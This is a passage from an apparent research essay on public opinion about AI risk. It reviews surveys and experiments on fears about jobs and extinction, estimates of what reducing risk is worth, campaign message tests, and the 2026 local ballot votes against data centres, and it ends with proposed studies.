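Worry about AI and jobs has risen since Menon and Zhang ran their experiment. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported a Gallup survey in which 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The figure was 13% when Gallup first asked in 2017. In a much larger Gallup survey of 23,717 workers in February 2026, described in LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement*, 18% thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025.

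The share of adults who expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the country over the next twenty years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71%, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited in WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*. Support for more regulation also grew by six points in Navigator Research's polls between December 2025 and October 2026.

People may have become more worried for reasons other than the harm getting closer. AI also became more capable over the same period, so job losses may have seemed more likely as well as more imminent. More people used AI at work, and industry leaders kept warning about unemployment. An experiment can hold these factors constant and change only the date, but the effect of timing can't be separated from them using the trend alone.

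Gallup's results help rule out one explanation, that workers were becoming more anxious about the economy in general. Worry about layoffs, reduced hours, lower wages and benefit cuts was largely stable over the year, according to dpa-AFX.

They also provide some evidence that nearness was not the main cause. If workers had mainly come to expect the harm sooner, worry should have grown a good deal among older workers, because a harm they once expected after retirement would now fall within their careers. Yet worry has been generally steady since 2018 among workers aged 45 and over, and has grown among younger ones. The two groups were about equally worried in 2017 and 2018, but by August 2026, 34% of workers under 45 were worried, compared with 19% of older workers. This is only weak evidence, because older workers may feel protected by their seniority, particularly as the signs of weaker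 hiring are in junior jobs.

### Whether today's attitudes will last

Some people who worry about catastrophe think current surveys reveal little about how the public will react once human-level AI is plainly near. They argue that people answer questions about AI by thinking of the systems they know, such as a chatbot that waits for instructions and has no apparent goals. Many people dismiss the danger because they cannot picture any other kind of AI, or because they assume it is too far off to worry about. An AI system that visibly pursued its own plans would remove both reasons. Opinion could then change within weeks, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when frightened people persuaded their friends and relatives to be frightened too.

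The history of job worries offers some support for this. Among American college graduates, the share who feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, as ChatGPT and similar tools appeared. Many of them had presumably heard predictions about automation for years, and a product they could try may have been more persuasive. If so, Menon and Zhang's null result is weak evidence about the future, because their participants only read about a harm.

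But experience can also reassure people. Frequent users of AI are less anxious about it, and they might see a more autonomous system as just another upgrade. Political loyalties could also keep concern from rising. American belief in climate change fell for a time as the parties took opposing sides, even though the evidence was growing.

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall (2026) predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. Hall distinguishes backlash, which includes demands for concrete, punitive policies, from anxiety. Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary, but the prediction can be tested, which makes it more useful than a general claim that the public will eventually react.

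A two-point rise in unemployment can leave plenty of time to pass laws, but a disaster that ended human control of AI would leave none. Public support for rules would have to grow in response to something earlier and less severe, such as a serious accident that people survived, and such an accident may not happen first.

### What would test the effect of timing

A better experiment would vary only the date of an AI catastrophe, keep its stated probability fixed, and ask whether participants support mandatory safety testing at a stated cost to themselves. It would also check whether they believed the date. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group, roughly ten times as many as Menon and Zhang had.

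Repeating Menon and Zhang's experiment with the original 2030 and 2060 texts would be cheaper. The 2030 date was about six years away when they ran it in 2024 and is now much closer. If people didn't find the 2030 date believable then but do now, the gap between the two groups should have widened.

Newer experiments mostly vary what people are told AI will do, rather than when it will happen. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial planned for 1,500 people, compares a video about technology replacing workers with one about technology making them more productive. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to give people in low- and middle-income countries information about one of six subjects, including job disruption and privacy, and then ask about regulation. Either trial could show whether beliefs about AI affect support for rules,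 but neither was designed to test whether support differs between a harm expected in 2030 and the same harm expected in 2060.

Following the same people over several years would be the best way to find out whether today's attitudes last. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* describes an experiment within a Japanese panel that has surveyed about 10,000 people per wave since April 2020. The experiment is about how many jobs are exposed to AI, but researchers could also use a panel like this to ask people when they expect human-level AI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and which rules they support. They could then see whether support rose among people who came to expect human-level AI sooner but thought a catastrophe no more or less likely than before.

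## Whether doubt that a catastrophe will happen lowers support for preventing it

People in the Swedish survey were far more likely to doubt that AI would ever escape human control than to expect it to happen late. Of the four kinds of distance, low likelihood also gives people the best reason to care less. A disaster in 2080 could kill as many people as one in 2030, but a disaster with a 1% chance is a smaller threat than one with a 50% chance. Doubters could therefore reasonably support rules somewhat less. It is harder to say how much less, and whether that depends on the rule.

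### How likely people think extinction is

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of American adults saw a high risk that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction, according to ABC News' account, carried by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Larger shares saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), AI eliminating many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and rising inequality (54%).

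"High risk" is vague. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call that high, because everyone would die, or low, because it probably won't happen. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), offered more levels of risk to choose from. Of the respondents, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. So the share of Americans who believe in the danger is 37% or 63%, depending on whether a moderate risk counts.

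Asking people for a percentage doesn't reliably show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in earlier work that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples about extinction from any cause in the next hundred years, and the median in both was 5%. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so at least one of these figures depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question or whom they asked. Many people probably have no settled number in mind.

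The public is not obviously more sceptical than the experts. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 6%. If experts want much more done about extinction than the public does, the main reason is probably not that they think it more likely.

### How support can be wider than belief

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war. In June, it asked 2,407 adults about a statement, signed by many AI researchers and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of those surveyed, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

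The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks nuclear war is the greatest danger can still think AI is dangerous enough to deserve attention. Another question in the April survey is a better measure of belief. On that question, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty, both far below 59%.

The fifty-year figure is higher because a longer period gives a disaster more time to happen. This makes it harder to compare how distant a harm is in time with how unlikely it is, since people who hear "within fifty years" may think of a harm that is both later and more probable.

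A small chance of a vast loss can justify precaution, which may be why many people who doubt the catastrophe still want to prevent it. In the simplest version of this argument, a rule is worth having if

p × e × L > c

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, e is the fraction of the risk that the rule removes, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of the rule. Suppose the loss is 10,000 on some scale. A testing law that costs 10 and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if p is above 1%. A ban that costs 400 and removes half of the risk is worth having only if p is above 8%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should therefore favour the testing law and oppose the ban, and would probably tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely.

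On this account, doubt should reduce support for drastic measures more than for mild ones. The tendency to overweight small chances, which Tversky and Kahneman described, would lead people to support both a ban and a testing law at lower perceived risks of catastrophe. But they would still have to think a catastrophe more likely to support the ban than to support the testing law.

Rethink Priorities' April survey provides some evidence that doubt lowers support for drastic measures more than for mild ones. People who thought extinction from AI within fifty years was more likely were more supportive of a pause on some AI research. They also tended to be more supportive of regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but that association was not robust. Overall, 70% favoured such regulation and 51% favoured a pause. Some doubters may accept regulation but not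 a pause, though the high support for regulation also left less room for belief to affect it.

The Politico poll also fits this pattern. In it, 48% of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Support for a pause was 15 points lower than the share who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. It was about the same as in Rethink Priorities' survey three years earlier, despite the developments in AI since then, but the two polls worded their questions differently.

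People can also support AI rules for reasons other than extinction. In the ABC poll, two thirds of adults said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Even if that group included everyone who saw a high risk of extinction, those people would make up only half of it. The rest may have been thinking of hacking or jobs. In their experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg presented the safety proposals as a way to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms", which a person could want without expecting a catastrophe.

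Differences between the parties also suggest that seeing a high risk of extinction explains only part of the support. Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk (40% compared with 24%), but 26 points more likely to say the government was doing too little (80% compared with 54%). If the parties differed only in how many people saw a high risk, the second gap could not be larger than the first. General attitudes to regulation, or to the Trump administration, presumably account for some of the second gap.

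### Why some people reject the priority

After the June survey, the same researchers asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement on extinction, and why. About 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted their explanations into themes, and one explanation could contain several:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
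| AI is not yet a threat | 22% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

People can make the most common objection, that other problems matter more, without doubting the risk from AI. But doubt is at least as important if we count everyone who said that AI would not cause extinction, could not cause it, would stay under control or belonged in science fiction. These answers add up to about 40%, or a little less if some people gave more than one.

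The statement's wording probably encouraged the complaint about priorities, because it puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison many people objected to. Some of them might have favoured a law on AI that made no claim about how AI ranks against other risks. People under the median age were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43% compared with 28%), often climate change. A campaign that presents AI as competing with climate change could therefore lose some young people who would otherwise be sympathetic.

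Many of those who said "not yet" seemed to think it obvious that a danger that does not exist today needs no attention today. That is a poor reason to put off safety testing, but people may not have been thinking of any particular remedy. People may also have disagreed for reasons other than the ones they gave when asked, such as a general dislike of alarming claims.

### Ranking extinction against other problems

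Coleman and colleagues found that people want society to work on preventing extinction but put several everyday problems ahead of it. They asked about extinction in general, with AI as one of several possible causes, so the results apply to AI only indirectly.

When 185 Americans considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth, with an average rank of 5.3. It ranked behind health care (2.6), poverty (2.8), education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The ranks for extinction were more spread out than those for any other issue, so some people probably put it near the top and many others put it near the bottom.

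Coleman and colleagues also asked the first sample how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median threshold was 30%, six times the median estimate of the risk, and 71% of the sample set a threshold higher than their own estimate. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%.

These answers suggest that doubt lowers support for prevention, because most people would put extinction first if they thought it likely enough. But many of the American answers contradict each other. If 63% agreed that extinction should already be the highest priority, and 71% gave numbers implying that it should not, then at least 34% did both. For these people, either the agreement or the numbers were not a considered view. The statement is easy to agree with, and few people have had to decide how probable a disaster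 must be before it outranks health care.

The argument for precaution also depends on people seeing the loss as vast. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) describes experiments with Caviola and Faber in which participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most thought going from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than going from 80% dead to everyone dead, so they were thinking mainly about the people who would die and gave less weight to the loss of all future generations.

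That judgment was easy to change. When the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from the first catastrophe but not from the second, more of them thought the final step was worse. A clear majority thought so after reading that the future would otherwise be extraordinarily long and good. But the case for safety rules doesn't depend on persuading people of this, because most already consider extinction very bad, and the deaths of everyone alive would be a large enough loss to justify many precautions.

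### Whether changing the odds changes the priority

If doubt lowers support, people who come to see extinction as less likely should give less priority to preventing it. Coleman and colleagues accidentally lowered participants' estimates of the chance of extinction. They gave some of their 568 participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. They hoped the training would make people take unlikely disasters more seriously. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the trained group and 12% in the control group.

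The group that thought extinction less likely gave it about the same priority as the other group did. On a seven-point scale that set extinction against current issues such as health care and education, the two groups differed by only 0.01 points. With a sample of this size, the true difference could be as large as about 0.16 SD in either direction, but the result does not suggest that priority closely follows estimated likelihood.

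The training also taught that a small risk can deserve attention when the stakes are high. That lesson could have raised the priority of preventing extinction as much as the lower estimates reduced it. An experiment that changed only the estimates would be more convincing.

Another of their experiments, with 1,000 participants, tried to lower how likely people think human extinction must be to deserve the highest priority. Half the participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half, presumably because thinking about the city first made the difference in scale obvious. Yet they gave extinction hardly any more priority over current issues than the other half did, and the difference of 0.07 SD could easily be due to chance. People seem to decide what matters most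 in some other way, and to come up with the probabilities only when a researcher asks for them.

### Reading that AI could end humanity

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

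The headlines about extinction made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms than the control group did.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact such harms would have 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. A drop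 as large as 0.42 therefore looks unlikely, although a very small one is still possible.

Whatever they read, participants still worried more about immediate harms than existential ones. They rated immediate harms as more likely and more within AI's capability, but thought the two would have about equal impact if they happened. Taken literally, that last rating is strange, because it treats the end of humanity as about equal to biased decisions. Perhaps people who don't believe in a catastrophe find it hard to rate its impact separately from its likelihood, or perhaps both harms were rated near the top of the scale.

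The experiments are less informative about support for rules. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI and about AI policies, but their article focuses on beliefs about the risks. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a survey of individuals also cannot show whether talk of extinction draws funding or regulators' attention away from present harms. Even if talk of extinction does not harm other causes, it may be a weak message. Extinction was the least effective theme in the message test reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025).

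### An audience that already believed

The Harvard event in March 2026 was a much longer attempt at persuasion than five headlines. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

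The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% was a move of only one range, because people chose from seven ranges of probability. The average rose by only 6 points, to 57%, and 61% of the audience chose the same range before and after. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

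Before anyone had spoken, 93% of the audience already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so that share had little room to rise. The event did raise the share who strongly agreed, from 73% to 85%. Even in this audience, more people agreed that the risk should be a priority than believed it was high, since only 57% had initially put it at 40% or more.

These results can't be assumed to hold for the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and the researchers could match both surveys for only 89 of about 180 people. There was no control group, and some people may have felt that they ought to move towards the speaker's view, even though their answers were anonymous. When other pollsters used the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The undergraduate figure is a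 reason not to treat the audience as typical even of its own university.

### Believing that the end is near

Very strong belief that a catastrophe will happen could in principle also lower support for preventing it. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is unavoidable has no reason to support prevention, because in the formula above a rule that removes none of the risk has no value, however large the risk.

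Americans who expect the world to end soon still seem to want action against global risks. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey by Billet and colleagues of 1,409 adults, nearly one in three of whom thought the world would end in their lifetime. Each person read about one type of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. Those who felt the end was closer rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme responses, including martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

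People who expected God or another supernatural force to end the world were less supportive of extreme measures to prevent it, perhaps because they thought nobody could or should stop it. The survey can't show that any of these beliefs caused the support, and only some participants read about technology. Still, it suggests that doubting an AI catastrophe will happen is a more common reason for inaction than despairing of preventing it.

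### What it would be worth to remove a small risk

Economists can estimate how much a society should pay to avoid a small chance of disaster. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of a life. This is not the price at which anyone would agree to die. It is a rate for trading money against small risks, and it implies that avoiding a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is worth about $1,000 to a person. For a 1% chance of death from AI, the same rate gives

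0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

Jones's estimate of $100,000 per person for removing a 1% risk is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5% of national income each year. A programme that only cut the risk from 1% to 0.75% would be worth $25,000 per person. Jones also built a fuller model that allows for uncertainty about how well the spending would work. In most of the cases considered, spending at least 1% of national income a year was justified, even with no value placed on future generations.

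Other models give even larger sums. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up 70% or more of a year's consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

Standard ways of valuing risk imply these figures, but nobody has been observed paying them. Jones compares them with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of national income in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That is closer to real behaviour, but people were responding to a disease that was already killing their neighbours, and government orders caused some of the lost income. It is therefore weak evidence of what people would give up to prevent a danger that many of them doubt.

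No published survey appears to include a question about how much people would pay, in taxes or higher prices, to make AI safer. The nearest substitute comes from Coleman and colleagues. In their first American sample, the median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction. Respondents guessed that it currently spends 2%. Eleven per cent is more than Jones's calculation calls for, but respondents were considering the world's money rather than their own, and they were not told what else would have to be cut.

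Even a direct question about payment might mostly measure how people feel about the issue. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* examined 16 threats to health and the environment and found that the average amounts people said they would pay were closely correlated with simple ratings of how important each threat was. A survey about AI could test for this by telling some people that the risk is 1% and others that it is 10%. If the second group offered hardly more than the first, the amounts would be expressions of concern, and doubt about the exact odds would matter little. If the second group offered several times as much, persuading doubters that the risk is higher could make them more willing to pay for rules.

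## Whether AI harms close to home win more support than remote ones

An AI harm can also seem remote because it would happen somewhere else or to other people. If this distance weakens support for rules, campaigners should win more support by talking about people's own jobs, children and towns than about humanity as a whole. A test of campaign messages in 2025 and a wave of American votes against data centres in 2026 both seem to fit this, although neither was about support for safety rules on AI models.

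### Jobs and children compared with extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes an October 2025 test in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

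Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. People had to choose between messages, so they could not call every one compelling. But the scores are only relative, so they don't measure how many people even the best message would move to sign a petition.

The ranking only roughly matches how close each harm is to most people's lives. Weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of mental health, although poor mental health is much closer to home. One message about a chatbot therapist pulled the mental health score down; people picked the other two mental health messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. With only three messages per theme, one badly received message can change a theme's rank. People without children ranked the children theme second of the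 six, so they were evidently responding to a danger to other people's families.

Extinction also seems less likely to most people than losing a job, and it is harder to picture, so a low score for extinction can't be attributed only to its distance from their own lives.

The test's four authors work for organisations with an interest in campaigning (the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations), and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to do badly. Still, the result depends on which 18 messages they chose.

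Being likely to act is also different from supporting safety rules. Someone moved by a message about jobs might sign a petition for retraining or an automation tax but have no opinion about testing advanced models, or they might not sign anything. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore be a poor theme for winning new laws, even though it scored highest.

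The paper argues that rules adopted because of harms close to home could also protect people from catastrophes. After reports of suicides linked to chatbots, for example, a legislature might require developers to test models before release, and the same testers could later look for more dangerous abilities. The paper concedes that lawmakers might instead stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent catastrophes. Google searches give the argument a little support. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several years of prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 along with news coverage of a teenager's suicide. But this is a single episode, and people who search for "AI regulation" may not support it.

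A campaign focused only on personal harm would also miss some people who are already concerned. In the ABC poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally.

### Opposition to data centres, near and far

The clearest case of local concern about AI turning into action is data centres, the large buildings of computers where companies train and run AI systems. If people acted mainly because the data centres were nearby, they would mind one in their own town much more than one elsewhere.

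In the ABC poll, 66% of adults opposed new data centres anywhere in the United States, and only slightly more, 72%, opposed one in their own community. At least 38% of adults must therefore oppose both, so more than half of the local opponents also oppose new centres elsewhere. The true overlap is probably much larger, so "not in my backyard" is a poor description of most of this opposition.

Other polls give different gaps, partly because their two questions are less alike. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported that a smaller share, 51%, called new data centres bad for the country. In a June poll by Reuters (2026) and Ipsos, 64% disagreed that building data centres rapidly was mainly a good thing, while fewer, 57%, would oppose one in their community. Someone can want slower construction and still accept a data centre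 nearby, so the ABC questions make a fairer comparison.

Living where construction is likely also seems to matter only a little. Opposition to a local data centre in the ABC poll was 78% in rural areas and 69% in cities, where people are much less likely to face one. Virginia has the densest cluster of data centres in the country, just outside Washington, D.C. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, reports that the share of Virginia voters who would be comfortable with a new one in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. People also turned against data centres in regions far from the cluster.

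### How wording changes the figure

Two surveys in early 2026 found very different levels of local opposition to data centers. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported 71% in March, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed people from mid-February to 20 March, found 49%.

Gallup offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", with no neutral choice. In Annenberg's survey, 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. If the neutral respondents had been forced to choose and had split like the others, 70% would have been opposed, almost exactly Gallup's figure.

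The missing neutral option probably doesn't fully explain the difference, though. Gallup also found far more strong opposition (48% compared with 31%), and people who feel neutral are unlikely to say they strongly oppose something just because they have to pick a side. Gallup told respondents that the data centre would support AI technology, which may have put some people off.

Many of the people who gave neutral answers probably had no opinion. CBS News' *More favor than oppose data centers in their area* (2026) reports, contrary to its headline, that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one. Many respondents were unsure, including most of those who said they knew nothing about data centres.

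Differences of this size make it risky to read a trend from polls by different companies. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) describes an August survey in which 75% of registered voters were opposed. After the November election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition at 57%. Opposition almost certainly did not fall that much in between. Repeated surveys by the same pollster are better evidence, and they show opposition rising. It had reached 61% in Annenberg's second survey, in June and July, with 25% still neutral.

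### The votes of 3 November

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois.

McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 results for limiting data center development and one in favour of it in the year to 13 November, with four more votes due in December. The count includes earlier votes such as the one in June in Monterey Park, California, where 86% approved a ban, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

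The measures varied widely in strictness. The most common, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electricity demand, usually 25 megawatts, which rules out the largest AI data centres but allows ordinary ones. Sunbury, Ohio, passed such a cap with 79% of the vote and Trenton did so with 80%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Other cities banned data centres of any size, including Urbana and Hubbard, where about three quarters of voters were in favour. Kansas voters adopted some of the most restrictive measures, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). One imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Elsewhere, voters required developers to win public approval for large projects or paused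 construction while officials wrote new rules, in some cases for only 180 days.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* explains that voters there turned down a requirement for public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects, which is not quite the same as voting for a data centre.

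A record of 40 out of 41 exaggerates how united the country is, because most of these votes took place where opponents had already organised. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found that citizens' petitions were behind 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled or already decided for 2026. In a survey reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), 57% of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and megawatt caps, well below the share in towns such as Sunbury and Trenton. Some of the difference may come from adults who had no opinion or didn't vote.

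The ballots are still better evidence of commitment than a survey because most of them changed the law, though nine of Byrne's 38 were only advisory. But voting on them took most voters little extra effort, since they were already filling in a ballot for the midterm elections. Gathering signatures took much more. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that opponents of a zoning plan in Frederick County, Maryland, submitted 24,053 signatures when they needed 15,611. Nothing comparable has happened over the testing of AI models.

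### Bills, water and noise

Nearness is only one possible reason for these results. A data centre can also make a voter's life worse in ordinary ways, and most opponents give reasons of that kind. When Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words, half mentioned the resources data centres consume, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself.

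Gallup also asked about nuclear plants, and only 53% opposed one in their area. Nuclear plants are much better known for the risk of catastrophic accidents, so fear of disaster is unlikely to be why data centres are so unpopular. A simpler explanation is that data centres use electricity, while power plants produce it.

Electricity bills don't fit well with the idea that nearness matters, because the cost spreads through the grid. WVXU's environment reporter, Isabel Nissley, said that data centres were driving up energy costs across Ohio. If so, a town that bans a data centre may only move it to the next county, and the town's residents will still pay higher bills. A local ban protects people much better from noise and heavy use of local water. People worried about bills should therefore want statewide limits, and many do. Trapnell cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary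 ban on new data centres.

Energy bills may also matter less than campaigners suggest. Among people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% opposed a local data centre, compared with 65% of those who didn't worry. The gap was much wider for worry about the environment (78% compared with 52%). As with AI rules, these gaps show only which worries go together with opposition, and people who dislike data centres for one reason may readily agree with other objections.

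### A simple way to act, at little cost

Local opponents also had a practical way to act on their concern. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents forced votes on two financing plans for data centres by submitting 425 signatures for each. A campaign to ban large data centres throughout Ohio needed 413,487 signatures and did not get its proposal onto the 2026 ballot. Opinion in Ohio differs little inside and outside city limits, but getting a statewide vote takes more work than getting a local one.

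Where the law does not allow a local vote, opposition may not show up in election results. Residents of Independence, Missouri, petitioned for a vote on tax breaks for a data centre, but a judge ruled that the city's ordinance was not subject to a referendum. Supporters of AI safety rules are usually in a similar position, because a town can refuse to rezone land for a data centre but has no obvious power to make a company in another state test its models. The lack of local votes on safety testing is therefore weak evidence about how many people want it.

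Restricting data centres also required little sacrifice from most voters. They mainly gave up future jobs and tax revenue that their town might never have received. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce considers these losses serious, and a study by its research foundation put data centre investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030. But projects already approved or under construction will largely go ahead, and nobody had to pay a new tax or give up a service they already used. If Urbana bans data centres, for example, its residents can still use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. The carbon taxes that Washington State voters rejected would have cost them money more directly.

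The ballots show that people will vote against AI companies' plans when they see a local problem, know a remedy and lose little by adopting it. Accepting a personal loss for AI safety is a harder test, and many of the same people might oppose a testing law that delayed a product they wanted or raised its price.

### Why these votes say little about safety rules

No ballot measure covered how developers should test or control AI models. Some voters may have used a data centre ban to express a wider fear of AI, since it was their only vote on AI. A cap on the size of data centres could also slow AI development if enough places adopted one. But a voter who cared only about noise would have voted the same way.

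Two Annenberg surveys suggest that opposition to data centres is largely separate from demand for AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, while the share of people who said the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed. If both came from the same growing worry, they should have risen together. Sampling error could hide a modest rise in demand for regulation, but probably not one of 12 points.

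Differences between AI users and nonusers also suggest that opposition to data centres is a poor measure of how many people fear AI. In the summer survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But opposition to a local data centre was only slightly lower among heavy users (60%) than among nonusers (64%), so liking AI evidently does little to make people welcome a data centre nearby.

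### What would separate the explanations

Election returns by neighbourhood could help show whether people voted for a ban because of noise and traffic or because of electricity bills. Voters in one city had the same ballot question and the same tax revenue at stake, and most probably pay similar electricity rates, but they live at different distances from a proposed site. If support for a ban was much higher in the neighbourhoods closest to the site, bills could not explain the difference. If support was about the same across the city, noise and traffic were probably not the main reason. Researchers would need to allow for differences in income, party and age between neighbourhoods.

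A conjoint experiment could separate the feeling of nearness from the effect of noise, which precinct results cannot do because both increase closer to the site. The experiment would describe proposed buildings to respondents and randomly vary each building's distance from them, effect on monthly bills, noise, water use and tax revenue. Some would be AI data centres, and others would be factories that used just as much power and water. If people opposed the nearer building even when it was silent and left their bills unchanged, nearness would matter in its own right. Stronger opposition to a data centre than to an otherwise identical factory would suggest that AI was part of the reason.

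Testing whether closeness affects support for safety rules would take another experiment, in which the harm came from an AI model rather than a building. Half the participants could read about a faulty model causing deaths at a hospital in their own county, and half about the same failure in a distant state, with the same death toll and the same chance of recurring. All of them would then vote on a national law requiring safety tests, at a stated cost to their household. Because the law would protect both places equally, any extra support among those who read about their own county would have to come from how close the harm seemed.

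## Whether support for AI rules becomes a political priority

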